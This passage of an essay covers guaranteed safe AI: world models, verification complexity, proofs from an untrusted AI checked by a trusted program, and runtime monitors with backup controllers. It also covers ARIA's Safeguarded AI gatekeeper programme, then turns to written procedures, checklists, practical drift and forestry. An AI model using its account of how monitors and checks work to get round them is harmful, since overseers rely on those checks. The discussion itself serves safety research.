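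The engineers may also be unsure which world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues allow them to use several models, either with a probability for each or as a set without probabilities. Suppose the engineers are 99% confident in a model where the hourly risk is one in a million, and give 1% to a model where it is one in a thousand. The average risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the model they think is probably wrong. If they have no basis for assigning probabilities, they have to keep both models and quote the higher risk, one in a thousand. Economists call this lack of a basis for probabilities Knightian uncertainty, and Ammann wants the programme's modelling languages to handle it as well as ordinary probability. Neither method accounts for models that nobody has thought of.

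Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people with nondeterministic models, which specify what someone might do but not how likely each action is. The proof then has to cover all of those actions. The battery example already treats the island's customers this way, since d can take any value in its range at any time.

### Bodies, societies and starting states

The islanders are easy to model because only their total demand for electricity matters. A patient with an insulin pump is harder to model, though easier than a society. The patient's response to insulin varies with food, exercise and illness, and nobody has a complete model of the body.

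Großmann (2026) gives an example in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* in which an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to another molecule. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same ability becomes dangerous. The relevant fact may not have existed when the system did the work. Großmann concludes that an accurate enough world model is "practically infeasible in open environments".

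The usual reply is to make the model more conservative. The pump's designers might not know how sensitive a patient is to insulin, but they could assume a wide range and require the pump to be safe throughout it. Wider assumptions leave the controller fewer safe actions, as the battery example shows. If the rest of the grid could be 50 megawatts out of balance instead of 20, the upper and lower limits on u would meet, and the network would have exactly one safe output at each frequency. Beyond 50 megawatts, no controller could meet the specification.

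A verifier that rejects every controller is still useful, because it shows engineers that they know too little to give the guarantee they wanted. But they may be tempted to narrow the range of conditions they consider until the proof succeeds. For a general-purpose AI adviser, I doubt that any range is both narrow enough to allow a proof and wide enough to make the proof useful.

A model that included everything people might do with an AI system's advice would include disasters, so the verifier would have to reject any useful adviser. The reply works much better for narrow tasks.

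Critics also object that nobody can fully measure a system's starting state. No doctor knows the condition of every cell in a patient's body, for example. The framework can handle this as it does the faulty meter, by requiring the proof to cover a range of possibilities. In the battery example, the frequency could start anywhere within the limits. This works when the controller can correct small differences before they matter, but it works badly when they grow, as they do in the weather, because the range of possible states then widens until it includes unacceptable ones.

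### How hard verification can be

Großmann makes three claims about alignment, the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. He argues that it is not well defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general, and that it would not be enough to make society safe. In support of the second claim, he collects results on how hard verification is in the worst case:

| What somebody wants to verify | Worst-case difficulty |
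|---|---|
| Simple properties of a common type of neural network (ReLU networks) | NP-complete |
| What a system with finitely many states does over time | PSPACE-complete |
| Simple properties of an idealised transformer, the type of network behind chatbots | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Non-trivial properties of programs in general | Undecidable |

For an NP-complete problem, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still, and EXPSPACE-complete ones can need an exponential amount of memory. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The battery network has a single input, so it is easy to check, but a controller that reads hundreds of meters could be far harder.

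These results rule out a fast verifier for all systems, but as Großmann says, they don't show that every particular system is hard to verify. A developer needs a fast verifier only for the system they want to deploy. They can choose a design that is easy to verify and refuse to deploy anything the verifier can't verify in time. This would reject some safe controllers, but it wouldn't let through an unsafe one.

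Developers can also separate finding a proof from checking it. Ammann's main example is the Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable. Finding such a function can be very difficult, but checking one is usually much easier. An AI system can therefore search for the function while a small, trusted program checks it. The AI system doesn't have to be trustworthy, because an invalid function will fail the check.

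So the complexity results seem less damaging to guaranteed safe AI than Großmann's other objection, that its guarantees depend on the specification and the world model. He accepts that people can solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions. He disagrees with Dalrymple and colleagues mainly about how far beyond those conditions a guarantee can extend.

Großmann's third claim, that alignment "does not compose", is a problem even on the island. He means that systems that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. Suppose the operator installs a second battery with its own copy of the certified network. At exactly 50 hertz, each network may deliver 30 megawatts. If both do so while the rest of the island has a surplus of 20 megawatts, the total surplus is 80 megawatts and the frequency jumps by 0.8 hertz. Both networks stayed within their limits, but K3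 was false because the other battery counted as part of the rest of the grid in each proof. The operator has to verify the two batteries together or give each a narrower range.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can prepare for a false assumption by checking the model while the system runs. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. The monitor checks whether sensor readings fall within what the world model allows, and the backup takes over if they don't.

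If the island's battery is idle and supply and demand are within 20 megawatts of each other, the frequency can change by at most 0.2 hertz in a second. If it falls from 50 to 49.7 hertz within a second, at least one assumption is false. The monitor can then switch to a simple backup that disconnects a few factories until the frequency recovers. Großmann cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide whether an action will cause harm. The monitor's task is easier because it only involves comparing two numbers.

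The monitor may still detect a problem too late. If the frequency falls straight to 49.4, it has already left the limits by then. The monitor also detects only departures that show up in its measurements. The backup needs domain assumptions of its own, such as that the switches work, and a safe state to aim for. Stopping for a while is often safe for a pump, but not for a helicopter in flight.

### What exists by late 2026

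ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest test of these ideas described here. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings behind a verified "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for applications.

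ARIA has since changed the plan. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but cancelled this in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary commercial AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The money went to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

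ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. But ARIA says the pace of progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

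By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In September, ARIA opened a further call for teams to prove security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack the results. The verification company Galois is developing Metron, an ARIA-funded benchmark of how well AI systems reason formally about code.

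Cybersecurity suits formal methods because much of what has to be modelled is software and hardware that people built to follow exact rules. According to ARIA's call for proposals (2026), the aim is to prove that a system's behaviour stays within its specification, which rules out whole classes of attack. This is more modest than predicting what an AI system will do to a patient or an economy.

The physical applications are at an earlier stage. One team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now working with industrial partners. Ammann lists power grids and medical devices among the intended uses, but ARIA has not reported a certified AI controller running either.

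The best evidence from outside simulation is older and doesn't involve AI. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, engineers put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The software included seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attack by security testers. This supports the claim that proven guarantees can hold against determined attackers. But the proofs concerned the software's behaviour, and the testers were trying to break into a computer, so nobody had to model the wind, the pilot or the people on the ground to decide whether they had succeeded.

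## How people use written procedures

Ladkin's specification for an aircraft began "if the crew do what the manual tells them", so it treated the crew's behaviour as a domain assumption. Even a disciplined crew may not satisfy that assumption, because a manual seldom settles exactly what its readers should do, and they have to work out the rest as they work.

### What readers bring to an instruction

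In *Writing and Representation*, Agre (1988) describes trying to find a friend's house from printed directions. He was supposed to take the middle road of a "three-way fork on the right", but he could see only two roads there, so he decided that a large driveway was the third. The road soon split again, and a big hand-painted sign marked the turning he needed, but by then he was looking for a house on the left and missed both. He came to the wrong house, but it was on the left and had a white Honda outside, as the directions had led him to expect, and the Honda made him reluctant to question his earlier choices.

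Everything in the directions was true. But Agre, a computer scientist who later studied how organisations rearrange work so that computers can record it, concludes that readers must work out what a text refers to again in every new setting. For example, "bear left" can be hard to apply at some of Boston's junctions.

He also describes learning to fold paper cranes from a friend who told the class to "make the legs skinnier". The cranes have no legs; she meant two flaps that later become the neck and tail. Some beginners couldn't see the flaps as legs until a classmate took one in each hand and made them walk. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called the knowledge behind such skills *tacit*, because people who have it know more than they can tell.

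*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) opens with an example from navigation. European navigators chart a course and try to stay on it. Navigators from Truk, in the Pacific, steer by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. They can point to their destination at any moment but can't describe their course, so their knowledge is tacit in the strict sense. People also use "tacit" more loosely, for things that somebody could write down but nobody has. A longer manual can help only with knowledge that people can put into words.

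Readers of instructions rely partly on knowing what to ignore. Suchman retells a study of a third-grade science lesson in which children tried an experiment with two equivalent pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, their classmates decided that the second was "luckier", and soon nobody would use the first. An adult knows that the choice of pan makes no difference. The teacher could have said so in the instructions, but couldn't have listed everything else that makes no difference.

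Suchman (1983) treats the incompleteness of office procedures as unavoidable. In her view, part of carrying out a procedure is working out what it means in a particular case.

### A photocopier with built-in advice

Suchman was an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Users of a large photocopier had complained that it was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. She spent about 20 hours in offices watching people use it for the first time, and found that it confused both them and her. She then studied a version with a computerised "expert help system", meant to guide beginners through each job on a screen.

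She chose tasks that she knew caused trouble, left first-time users alone with the machine, and filmed them. Many worked in pairs, which was useful because partners tell each other what they think is going on. She set out her transcripts in four columns. Two covered the users, separating what the machine could detect from what it could not. The other two gave what the machine displayed or did, and the designers' reason for it.

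The computer could detect almost none of the users' actions. Sensors registered whether certain covers were open and whether there was paper in a tray, and the computer recorded which options users selected on the screen. It could not detect what people said, where they pointed, what was printed on the page or whether there was a document on the glass.

At the start of a job, users answered questions about their originals and the copies they wanted. The software used the answers to select a plan, a list of steps with requirements for each. It worked backwards from the last step until it found a requirement that the machine's current state didn't meet, then displayed the instruction for meeting that requirement. This let it skip instructions that users no longer needed, as it did when one pair repeated a job with the cover already closed.

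Several pairs copying from a bound document got stuck because of the same method. The copier had a large hinged unit on top and a small sliding cover for the glass underneath it.

1. The screen shows an instruction to pull a latch and raise the unit. The users do so, and a sensor registers the change.
2. The next instruction is to put the document face down on the glass and slide the "document cover" to the left until it latches.
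3. The users take the whole hinged unit for the document cover and push it down. In one pair, somebody objects that the instruction said "left".
4. The software checks its requirements. The unit has to be up, and it is down, so the screen returns to the instruction to raise it.
5. The users see a new display and assume that they have done the last step correctly. One of them admits that she didn't slide anything, she "just banged it down", but they carry on.

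They then read the instruction to raise the unit, remembered that they had already raised it, and didn't know what to do. One pair concluded that the machine was about to start by itself, and waited. Another chose "Change task description" and returned to the opening questions. A third pair raised the unit again, reread the next instruction and noticed the real cover underneath.

Suchman explains the confusion by comparing the display with conversation. If you follow an instruction and the other person gives you the next one, you probably did it correctly. If they repeat the same one, they either want you to do it again or think you got it wrong. People don't repeat an earlier instruction to tell you that you have just undone its effect, so the users had no reason to read the display that way.

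In another case, nothing seemed wrong until later. The instruction was to load all the pages of an unbound document together, but a user who wanted four copies of a three-page document loaded only the first page. A sensor detected paper in the tray, which met the requirement, so the machine made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" she asked, and looked at the screen, which showed that the copies were ready. Anyone beside her who knew the machine would have understood her mistake from that question.

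Xerox could have fixed some of these faults with a better label or another sensor. Suchman grants that a simple test might have caught the single page, but says her general point stands because not every misunderstanding is so easy to test for. Her study covers one machine and people who had never used it, so it doesn't show how often such trouble occurs. It does explain why the trouble was hard to escape, since the machine had only a few switches to go on and no access to what the users said and saw.

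### Where the repair manual gave out

Xerox's copier technicians, who had years of experience, also had trouble with documents. The anthropologist Julian Orr, a colleague of Suchman's and a former technician himself, followed a group of them on their calls and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). Xerox had given them manuals structured as decision trees, which they could follow without understanding the fault. A technician looked up the machine's error code, ran a test, and turned to a different page depending on the result, until reaching an instruction to adjust or replace a part.

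Following the manual was often enough, but it could cover only faults that someone had foreseen. In one case Orr witnessed, a machine produced error codes that didn't fit the way it kept crashing. The technician called in a specialist, who was baffled as well. They could have replaced the machine, but that would have been expensive and embarrassing. Instead they ran it, watched it fail, and told each other about other machines that had failed in similar ways. Each story suggested another test or ruled out a cause, and eventually they could explain both the codes and the crashes.

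The result then became a story for other technicians. After a change in the copier's design, a fault in one high-voltage part no longer burned out a circuit board but crashed the machine, which restarted with an error code for a different problem. A technician who had heard this over lunch would know to suspect that part on seeing the code. Orr argues that the group kept its knowledge in such stories, and that technicians told them partly to show that they were good at the job.

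Written information was still useful to the technicians in these stories. They used the manual's tests and diagrams, and Xerox later gave them a shared database called Eureka, where they could post tips for other technicians to check and use. Much of what they knew was tacit only in the looser sense that nobody could write it in the manual until the machines had failed in particular ways. But they resented documents that gave them the next step without the reason for it, because they had nothing to reason from when the steps ran out.

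### Do plans determine what people do?

Suchman compares plans, including unwritten ones, to maps. Travellers can see the country around them, so a map doesn't need to show every detail, but for the same reason a map can't determine where they put their feet. Plans are resources for action, which people use to prepare, check their progress and explain afterwards what they did. These explanations tend to leave out whatever the plan didn't mention, which makes the action seem closer to the plan than it was.

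Suchman was arguing against researchers in cognitive science and AI who treated purposeful action as the execution of a plan. The psychologist Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied in detail in *Situated Action* (1993), concentrating on an example from the 1987 book version of her thesis. A canoeist above a set of rapids plans a route down, but Suchman says that once in the water "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on skill.

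Suchman says that canoeists abandon their plans once they are in the rapids. Vera and Simon think experienced canoeists would find this absurd. In their view, anyone who expects to abandon the plan halfway down shouldn't be on the river, and they cite stunt performers who say that nearly all the work of a stunt is in the planning. Vera and Simon also say that Suchman misunderstands what a plan is. They argue that most plans are strategies for choosing each action according to what is happening at the time, not fixed sequences of actions, so a good plan for the rapids includes ways to recover after drifting off course.

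Vera and Simon's other main argument concerns skills that people use without thinking. A driver on a bend isn't aware of deciding how far to turn the wheel. Suchman and others take this as a sign that skilled people deal with the situation directly, without consulting a description of it. Vera and Simon reply that awareness is irrelevant. The driver's brain still has to recognise a bend in a complicated pattern of light and connect it to a movement of the arms. They think a rule such as "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left" is a fair description of that connection.

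Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993) and Clancey's *Situated action* (1993) reply to Vera and Simon. Clancey objects that the representations in a computer model are stored descriptions that a human interpreter wrote, whereas those in the brain are neither fixed nor in any language. If so, a rule that correctly predicts a driver's movements might not be what produces them.

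For written procedures, the dispute depends largely on what counts as a plan. If a plan includes every response that a skilled canoeist has ready, Vera and Simon are probably right that it guides the canoe all the way down the rapids, but nobody has that plan on paper. A card the canoeist could write for a beginner would be much closer to Suchman's map, and a beginner who had only the card would be in serious danger.

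Suchman's photocopier study also shows that a strategy can fail in the same way as a fixed list, because it can respond only to differences that the person or machine carrying it out can detect. The copier's help system already did what Vera and Simon ask of a good plan, since it chose each instruction according to the machine's current state. But its conditions were about covers and trays, so it could not detect that users had mistaken one part for another.

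### Work-as-imagined, work-as-done and working to rule

Safety researchers distinguish *work-as-imagined* from *work-as-done*. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, defines work-as-imagined as the assumptions people have, stated or not, about how work should be done, and work-as-done as how people actually do it, either on one occasion or routinely.

Everyone imagines work, including the people who do it. Someone who plans her own day soon notices when the plan isn't working, and can change either the plan or what she does. Hollnagel sees more difficulty when one group imagines the work of another, at a different time and place. The people who write a procedure may never learn how it turned out. He adds that work-as-imagined depends on a "World-as-Imagined", which corresponds to Zave and Jackson's domain assumptions. For example, a procedure that takes ten minutes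 with two nurses may not go as planned when one of them is off sick.

Factories that make computer chips or medicines can come close to the imagined world, because small deviations there are so costly that controlling nearly everything is worthwhile. Hollnagel thinks most industries, including aviation, can't do this and perhaps shouldn't want to. He argues that forcing staff to comply won't work if the conditions the procedure assumes don't exist, and that rewriting the procedure to match current practice won't work for long, because the practice keeps changing. He recommends instead finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation "within acceptable limits". That seems sensible, but somebody has to set the limits, and staff then need a rule about them.

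Trade unions have long made use of the gap between written rules and actual work. In a *work-to-rule*, staff stay at work but follow every regulation exactly and do only what their job descriptions require. This slows the organisation down, and managers find it hard to punish people for obeying the rules. In *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers with a grievance sometimes bring the city's traffic to a standstill by obeying the whole traffic code.

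Following written procedures exactly can slow work, partly because many rules allow for the worst case, and staff normally judge when a quicker check will do. Small delays add up quickly. Suppose 50 lorries an hour arrive at a customs post. An officer who glances at the papers of familiar drivers takes a minute per lorry on average and can handle 60 an hour, so there is little or no queue. If a full inspection takes a minute and a half, the officer can handle only 40. The queue grows by ten lorries an hour, and after an eight-hour shift 80 are waiting.

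Staff also do much that no rule requires, such as phoning a colleague to warn of a late delivery. When departments write their rules separately, the rules may conflict, and somebody has to decide every day which to bend. During a work-to-rule, nobody makes these decisions, so problems go up to managers who are not used to handling them.

A work-to-rule isn't quite a fair test of the rules, however, because workers still have to interpret them, and they do so to cause delay. If a regulation requires a "thorough" inspection without specifying how long that takes, officers with a grievance will choose an interpretation that takes longer.

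### What a checklist can add

People leave things out in practice, just as written procedures do. Experienced surgical teams sometimes forget to give antibiotics before the first cut, or begin without everyone knowing who is in the room. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. Staff go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the sponges at the end.

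Two large studies of surgical safety checklists came to different conclusions. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) covered eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) was published after most of the province's hospitals had adopted one.

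| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant, and the study was large enough for its results to make an effect like the earlier one very unlikely there. Deaths in the eight hospitals fell by nearly half, while the Ontario results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise.

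Both studies compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, without a control group, but they collected different data. In the eight hospitals, local leaders introduced the checklist to their colleagues, and observers recorded what the teams did. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Urbach and colleagues used administrative records and knew when each hospital had adopted a checklist, but not how its teams used it. The province had begun to require hospitals to publish how often they completed the checklist, and the hospitals reported that they nearly always did, but a team can tick the boxes without doing the checks.

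The Ontario teams may have changed their documents more than their practice, as the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested in an editorial published with the Ontario study. But the first study may have overestimated the effect. Its result rests on about 56 deaths before and 32 after, the teams knew that researchers were watching, and other improvements may have happened at the same time. Most of the fall in deaths came from the poorer hospitals. In the richer ones, the death rate went from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ontario's hospitals resembled the richer ones and started with fewer deaths to prevent.

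A Norwegian trial, reported by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in 2015, avoids some of these weaknesses. The researchers introduced the checklist to surgical departments in two hospitals in a random order, so they could use the departments still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can prevent harm when teams use it to check things and talk to each other, and that just requiring hospitals to have one achieves much less.

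### How local practice drifted in northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and air controllers in a radar plane were watching the area. Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, found no single mistake that would explain the accident. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he attributes it to what he calls *practical drift*, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure.

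American forces had been patrolling the zone for about three years. Under the written rules, fighters had to search it for enemy aircraft before anyone else went in. The helicopter crews often had to fly early and at short notice, and entering first had become normal for them. They were also supposed to change their radio frequency and electronic identification code at the boundary, but they kept the outside settings, and the controllers had got used to leaving them on the outside frequency.

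Each of these habits made someone's work easier, and for years none of them caused harm. But that morning the F-15 pilots had good reason to believe they were the first to enter the zone. Their radar picked up two helicopters that didn't return the code for friendly aircraft inside the zone, and the pilots couldn't hear the helicopter crews on the radio. The pilots flew past to look at them, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired. The controllers, some of whom had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier, didn't stop them.

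Snook's most important observation is that each group had adapted its own practice while assuming that the others still followed the written rules. The rule that fighters go in first was an instruction to the helicopter crews, but the fighter pilots also used it as a description of what they would find. When the crews stopped following the rule, nobody told the pilots that this description was no longer true.

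### Trusting the rule or the practice

Orr's technicians and the helicopter crews departed from their documents because the work seemed to require it. The technicians soon found out whether they were right, because they could see whether the copier worked. The crews could enter the zone early for years without learning anything about the danger, because the danger depended on an encounter that hadn't happened yet. Experience is a good reason to prefer a practice over a rule only if a wrong practice would have visibly failed.

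Surgeons are often in the crews' position. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year would see three deaths at a death rate of 1.5%, and between one and two at 0.8%. Nobody could tell from a difference that small whether the checklist was working. Researchers who count thousands of operations may be able to, so a rule based on their results can contain knowledge that no surgeon could gain from experience alone. This argument doesn't apply to a rule that nobody has tested.

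The risk of departing from a rule also depends on who else relies on it. If a technician skips a test in the manual, the consequences mostly fall on one machine and its owner, and the technician is there to deal with them. A radio code is useful only if everyone uses the same one, even if another code would have been just as good. A person who departs from such a rule can't judge the risk from their own work, because it depends on what other people will do.

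People can depart from a rule more safely if they know what it is for. A nurse who knows that a second signature is meant to catch a wrong dose can arrange another check when no colleague is free. If she knows only that she needs two signatures, she may wait while the patient gets worse, or ask somebody to sign without looking.

Even a justified departure from procedure can become dangerous if other people don't know about it. The technicians told one another what they had found, and Xerox eventually gave them somewhere to record it. The American forces could have made the helicopter crews wait for the fighters, or changed the rule and given the fighter pilots the times of the early flights. With either step, the fighter pilots' belief about the zone would have been true.

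## Reorganising work so that computers can record it

If the American forces had made the helicopter crews wait for the fighters, they would have changed practice to match a document. Organisations often do this when they install computer systems. A computer can record only the kinds of event its programmers provided for, so people rearrange their work until it consists of such events. In his 1994 article *Surveillance and capture*, Philip Agre called this *capture* and contrasted it with surveillance, which people usually imagine as somebody watching them, as the secret police did. A hidden watcher can leave an activity as it is, but capture comes from applied computing, where designers reorganise the activity so that computers can track it in real time.

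### Five stages in a lending library

Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divides capture into five stages and uses a library's lending system as his example.

In *analysis*, a systems analyst studies what the librarians do and reduces it to basic elements. Some are things that will have entries in a database, such as patrons and books. Others are actions that change those entries, such as checking a book out, returning it or declaring it missing. Nothing in the library changes yet. If the analyst overlooks something the librarians do, such as reserving a book for somebody, she should add it to her description.

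In *articulation*, the analyst writes a *grammar of action*, a set of formal rules that generates every sequence of actions the library permits. Agre takes the word "grammar" from formal language theory, where it means rules that determine which strings of symbols belong to a language. To illustrate (the symbols are not Agre's), let C stand for checking a book out, R for returning it and M for declaring it missing. A simple grammar for one book might allow any number of CR pairs, followed by an optional C and then an optional M. It permits CRCM, in which one borrower returns the book and the next loses it. It doesn't permit CC, because a book can't go out twice without coming back. The grammar also doesn't cover finding a missing book, so the analyst would soon have to add a fourth action.

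At the *imposition* stage, the library requires people to follow the grammar. They have to organise what they do so that the system can "parse" it, or break it down into permitted actions. Agre's library installs a theft detector and posts a guard near the door so that nobody can leave with a book without checking it out first. Other organisations introduce step-by-step procedures or build corridors that lead people from one place to the next in the right order.

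Suppose a librarian sometimes lends a book to a regular reader without writing anything down. During analysis, this is evidence that the analyst's description is incomplete. After the description is imposed, the same loan breaks a rule. The description's direction of fit has changed, as it does when a software team stops revising a specification and gives it to the programmers. Here, though, librarians and readers have to conform, and they may not know that the rule began as a summary of what one analyst happened to see.

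Imposing a description on the world also makes it more accurate. "Every book that leaves has been checked out" was a domain assumption that was probably false until the guard arrived. Anyone who later compares the records with the shelves will find that they agree well, and may conclude that the analyst understood lending, although much of the agreement is due to the guard.

*Instrumentation* provides the means of recording. The library sticks bar codes on its books, and staff scan them for each transaction. Instrumentation can happen at the same time as imposition or much later. It is easiest when people already do the work on a computer, because their commands are the actions in the grammar. It is usually easy in buildings too, because imposition has already made most of the necessary changes.

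In *elaboration*, people find new uses for the records as they accumulate. Agre mentions surveillance, marketing, giving advice, evaluating performance and controlling quality. In an invented case, a town council might tell the library to discard any book that nobody has borrowed for five years. Whether that is sensible depends on what the records contain:

| What happens | What the computer records |
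|---|---|
| A reader borrows a book and brings it back | A loan and a return |
| A reader uses a book at a table every week and puts it back on the shelf | Nothing |
| A borrower passes a book to three friends, and the last one returns it | One loan and one return |

The librarians know that people often read the local history books at the tables, but the council has only the loan figures, so it may throw those books away.

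### The price of structure

The more structure a system imposes, the more it can do with the records, but somebody has to supply that structure. Agre points out that people may have to fill in forms, swipe cards or describe their work in a fixed list of approved terms. They may resist, work more slowly or use the system only superficially. One of his examples is software that records the reasons for each design decision. Engineers could later search these records, or even use them in simulations. But the designers have to break their reasoning into small units and enter each one, which can slow them down so much that the records aren't worth having.

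The people who do the extra work of recording are often not the ones who benefit. Suppose the library wants to know why people borrow books, and staff have to pick a reason from a menu for each loan. If this takes 20 seconds and there are 300 loans a day, staff spend 100 minutes a day on it, and readers wait for the same total time. The benefit goes to whoever plans next year's purchases, and it may be small, because busy staff will soon learn to pick the first reason on the menu, whether or not it is right, to save time.

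Agre was writing for designers of devices that respond to their surroundings, such as a room that helps people hold a meeting. The room's software would have to know who is taking part and who just happens to be nearby, whether the meeting has begun or people are still chatting, and which agenda item they have reached. These are harder to detect than the temperature, because they depend on how the people in the room treat what is going on. Agre gives designers three options, and calls all of them unpalatable:

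1. Record only physical quantities such as temperature, or things that people already do through a computer.
2. Impose a detailed grammar, for example by making the chair press a button at the start of each item.
3. Leave people alone and guess, using something a machine can detect as a rough stand-in for what the designers want to know.

Agre doubts that systems can avoid capture for long by guessing what people mean. In one of his examples, a screen displayed changing information to passers-by while a camera watched their heads. If somebody glanced at the screen, the software treated this as interest in the topic. A wrong guess did little harm, but the designers found that people wanted better cues about how the system worked and what they could do to control it, so a glance was becoming a command. Agre concludes that guesses become a problem as soon as the system's choices matter to anyone,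 because no machine can detect what people mean with perfect reliability unless they cooperate. He expects that meeting software would "fail annoyingly" if it guessed when a new item had begun, though he leaves open how much artificial intelligence might eventually infer.

### Growing a forest to fit the tables

German foresters who wanted better records had to change the forest. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott uses this as a parable of *legibility*, the simplified order that lets an administration see and manage what it governs.

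In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much their forests would yield. Scott describes how Johann Gottlieb Beckmann measured a sample plot. His assistants walked through it side by side and marked every tree with a nail in one of five colours, depending on the tree's size. Each assistant had started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could count the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of a given size contained, and checked the results against real trees. With tables of these figures and some field tests, a forester could estimate the wood in a whole forest.

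Foresters, who had until then fitted their tables to the forest, began to change the forest to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted large areas in straight rows with trees of a single species and age. The historian Henry Lowood, whom Scott quotes, says that such forests "transformed the Normalbaum from abstraction to reality".

The new forests had advantages. Inexperienced crews could follow written instructions, merchants could buy logs of similar length and width, and researchers could test a fertiliser on rows of nearly identical trees. Foresters usually planted Norway spruce, a hardy tree that grew fast and produced valuable wood. One rotation, the time from planting to felling, could take 80 years. Profits from the first rotation were so high that owners made little effort to return to mixed forests, and the domestic supply of wood stopped falling. Peasants did much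 worse because they lost the grazing, food and medicines the old forests had provided.

The foresters' own problems came with the second rotation. Scott quotes a description of pure spruce stands that fell by one or two site classes, the grades used for timber, within two or three generations. This was "a production loss of 20 to 30 percent", and it took about a century to become obvious. According to Scott, the first spruces had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up over a long time, and the foresters had removed the dead wood and litter that would have renewed it. Insects that specialised in spruce also multiplied, and storms could flatten whole stands of trees of the same age. To compensate, foresters put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees and introduced ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after.

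In Zave and Jackson's terms, the foresters relied on the domain assumption that the soil would stay fertile. They made this assumption false by changing the forest to match their tables. The tables covered the size and age of trees but not the soil, so nobody could have discovered the problem by reading them. A forester who planted a stand was also unlikely to live long enough to compare it with the next one.

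The 20 to 30 percent loss in later spruce is measured against earlier spruce, not against the mixed forest that spruce replaced. If, hypothetically, the first spruces had produced twice as much wood as the mixed forest, a 25 percent fall would still leave the second generation 50 percent ahead of it. So the loss is good evidence that the foresters' forecasts were wrong, but it doesn't show that they would have got more timber by leaving the old forest alone.

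Scott also says, misleadingly, that Germans coined the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", for the worst cases. According to von Detten's *Umweltpolitik und Unsicherheit* (2010), the German debate about Waldsterben began in 1981 and 1982, and the forests that people had predicted would soon die survived. That debate was mainly about air pollution, so it is weak evidence about spruce plantations.

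Perry (1998), in *The Scientific Basis of Forestry*, supports Scott's general account but gives more weight to economics. In the mid-1800s, German foresters adopted a theory that charged interest on land and standing timber, which favoured trees that grew fast and could be felled young. In the 1960s, Germany began to convert its state forests back to mixed woodland. (Scott and Perry both draw on the German forester Richard Plochmann, so their accounts aren't fully independent.)

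Elsewhere, timber companies kept their plantations and improved them. Perry reports that the first genetically improved loblolly pines in the southern United States produced an estimated 12% more wood, and that nitrogen fertiliser increased growth by an average of 16% to 26% in parts of the Pacific Northwest. These gains are not much smaller than the German losses. But Perry is unsure whether such intensive methods can be sustained, and complains that foresters adopted them without properly testing the alternatives.

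### What people gain from standard records

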